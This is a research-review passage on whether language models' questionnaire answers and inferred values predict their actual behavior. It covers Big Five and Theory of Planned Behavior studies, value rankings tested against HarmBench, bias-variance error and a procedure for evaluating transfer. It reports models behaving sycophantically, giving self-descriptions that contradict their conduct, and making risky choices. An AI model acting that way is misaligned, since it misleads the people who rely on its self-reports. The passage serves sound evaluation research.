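Asking a model to describe itself is easier than watching it play games. Psychologists have found that in people, broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2, while stated intentions about a specific action predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of 11 language models. They compared the Big Five personality questionnaire with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about one action in one situation, such as how carefully the model intends to play a particular card game.

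The table shows how well the specific questions predicted behavior when a model answered them in the same conversation as the task.

| Task | Average correlation within a model |
|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy, or giving in to social pressure | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 |
| Implicit bias in an association test | −0.59 |

The best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 on the first three tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero. The specific questions averaged 0.40 on those tasks, close to the figure for people, though that still leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. On implicit bias, the models that said they intended more strongly to avoid stereotypes made more stereotyped associations, a reversal Kocielnik and colleagues had expected from research on people. The models also differed greatly. Across all four tasks,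 the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so predicting the opposite of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet said would have been more accurate.

When the questionnaire and the behavioral test take place in one conversation, the model can read its own answers before it acts and may stay consistent with them. A deployed model has no such answers to read, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test in separate conversations. The relationship between answers and behavior held for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. They found that sycophantic behavior wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but didn't bring their behavior into line. *The Personality Illusion* similarly reports that personas changed how models described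 themselves but had little or inconsistent effect on their behavior.

Contreras (2026) tried to remove one possible cause of the failure, the use of questions designed for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, he built a 300-item questionnaire from the ways language models themselves behave and gave it to 25 models, but their answers still didn't predict their behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality. The scores held up moderately well when the researchers changed the wording, but they didn't match the models' behavior in realistic tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

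Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the difference between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes depends partly on how researchers ask, and that most earlier tests forced a choice between two options. An evaluator who finds that forced choices don't predict other behavior should therefore allow ties and test again.

### Predicting which model is riskier

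Values inferred from choices have predicted behavior better than self-descriptions in at least one setting. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* ranks 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, by how often a model's choices favor each one across 3,000 written dilemmas. Models generally ranked privacy high and creativity low. The rankings predicted both risky choices in the dilemmas and risky behavior in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that was not used to produce the rankings.

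The HarmBench result is stronger evidence than the risky choices within the dilemmas, which come from the same kind of data as the rankings. But Slama and colleagues point out that the correlation is between models, not within one. If models that rank privacy higher tend to refuse more harmful requests, an evaluator could use the rankings to pick the safer of two models, but not to predict which requests that model will refuse.

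The number of models also limits this kind of forecast. If 16 values were independent and none predicted the behavior, testing each at the 5% level would still produce at least one apparent predictor more than half the time. An evaluator who finds a value that seems predictive in one group of models should check it on models outside that group.

### How much of the behavior anyone could predict

Some failures of transfer have nothing to do with preferences. If a model behaves differently each time it does the same task, no measurement will predict what it does on a particular occasion. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates this randomness from systematic error with a standard formula:

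error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an agent should set a price of $10, and over many attempts its prices average $12 with a standard deviation of $2. The squared bias and the variance are both 4, so the mean squared error is 8. Half of that error comes from variance, a share the researchers call *error-incoherence*. On a multiple-choice question, an agent shows bias if it keeps choosing the same wrong answer and variance if its answer changes between attempts.

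The researchers connect variance with accidents and bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In an artificial environment they built to check their findings, variance accounted for almost all the error as models grew very large. This fits Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture, described in the first section, that more intelligent systems behave less coherently.

Variance can account for a larger share of a model's error even as the amount of error it causes falls. If a larger model cuts the total error from 100 to 10 while the share from variance rises from 50% to 80%, the error from variance falls from 50 to 8. The systematic error, or bias, needn't reflect a preference, because a model that misreads an instruction the same way every time also has a large bias.

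Randomness in an agent's choices limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If an agent approves a payment in 80% of identical runs, the best possible forecast, that it will approve, is right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 76% would then be close to the maximum, though it would look mediocre next to the 94% that evaluators report for pairwise questions.

### How to test for transfer

Suppose a charity wants to use a language model to screen grant applications, and an evaluator wants to know whether the model's elicited preferences will predict its recommendations. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

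1. Define the decision to be predicted, and write down in advance what result would count as success. Slama and colleagues registered beforehand that an effect in two of their five models would count as weak evidence that it generalizes and an effect in four as strong evidence.
2. Fit the preferences on choices that resemble that decision. Here the evaluator should have the model compare realistic applications, with the instructions it will have in use, instead of asking which causes it likes.
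3. Run some cases several times, in separate conversations, to find out how often the model repeats its own decision. Abels and colleagues did this with 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game.
4. Hold out whole settings. The evaluator might fit on health, education and housing applications and predict the recommendations on animal welfare. Holding out random pairs would only test interpolation.
5. Compare the forecast with one that ignores preferences. This could be the most common recommendation, or a simple rule such as favoring the cheaper project.
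6. If nothing transfers, show that the test could have detected an effect. Zhou and Ackerman's plea to try hard did this for their judges.

The evaluator can then place the forecast between the baseline and the ceiling. Suppose always predicting the most common recommendation is right 70% of the time, predicting from the preferences is right 76% of the time, and the model repeats its own decision 80% of the time. The forecast from the preferences then achieves 60% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

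The fourth step limits how confident the evaluator can be. Ten thousand applications from four fields provide only four tests of whether preferences carry over to a new field, so adding a fifth field helps more than adding another thousand applications. The evaluator should also change the instructions in some of the held-out settings, since new information changed the fitted costs in the medical-diagnosis study. Prompts should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

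Failures should be reported separately for each setting, because an average can hide them. Suppose forecasts based on a model's elicited preferences beat the baseline by 12 percentage points when the model ranks applications and by 2 points when it decides which to decline, but trail it by 5 points when the model divides a budget between them. The average is a gain of 3 points, which looks like modest success. But a charity that plans to let the model divide the budget would get better forecasts from the baseline.
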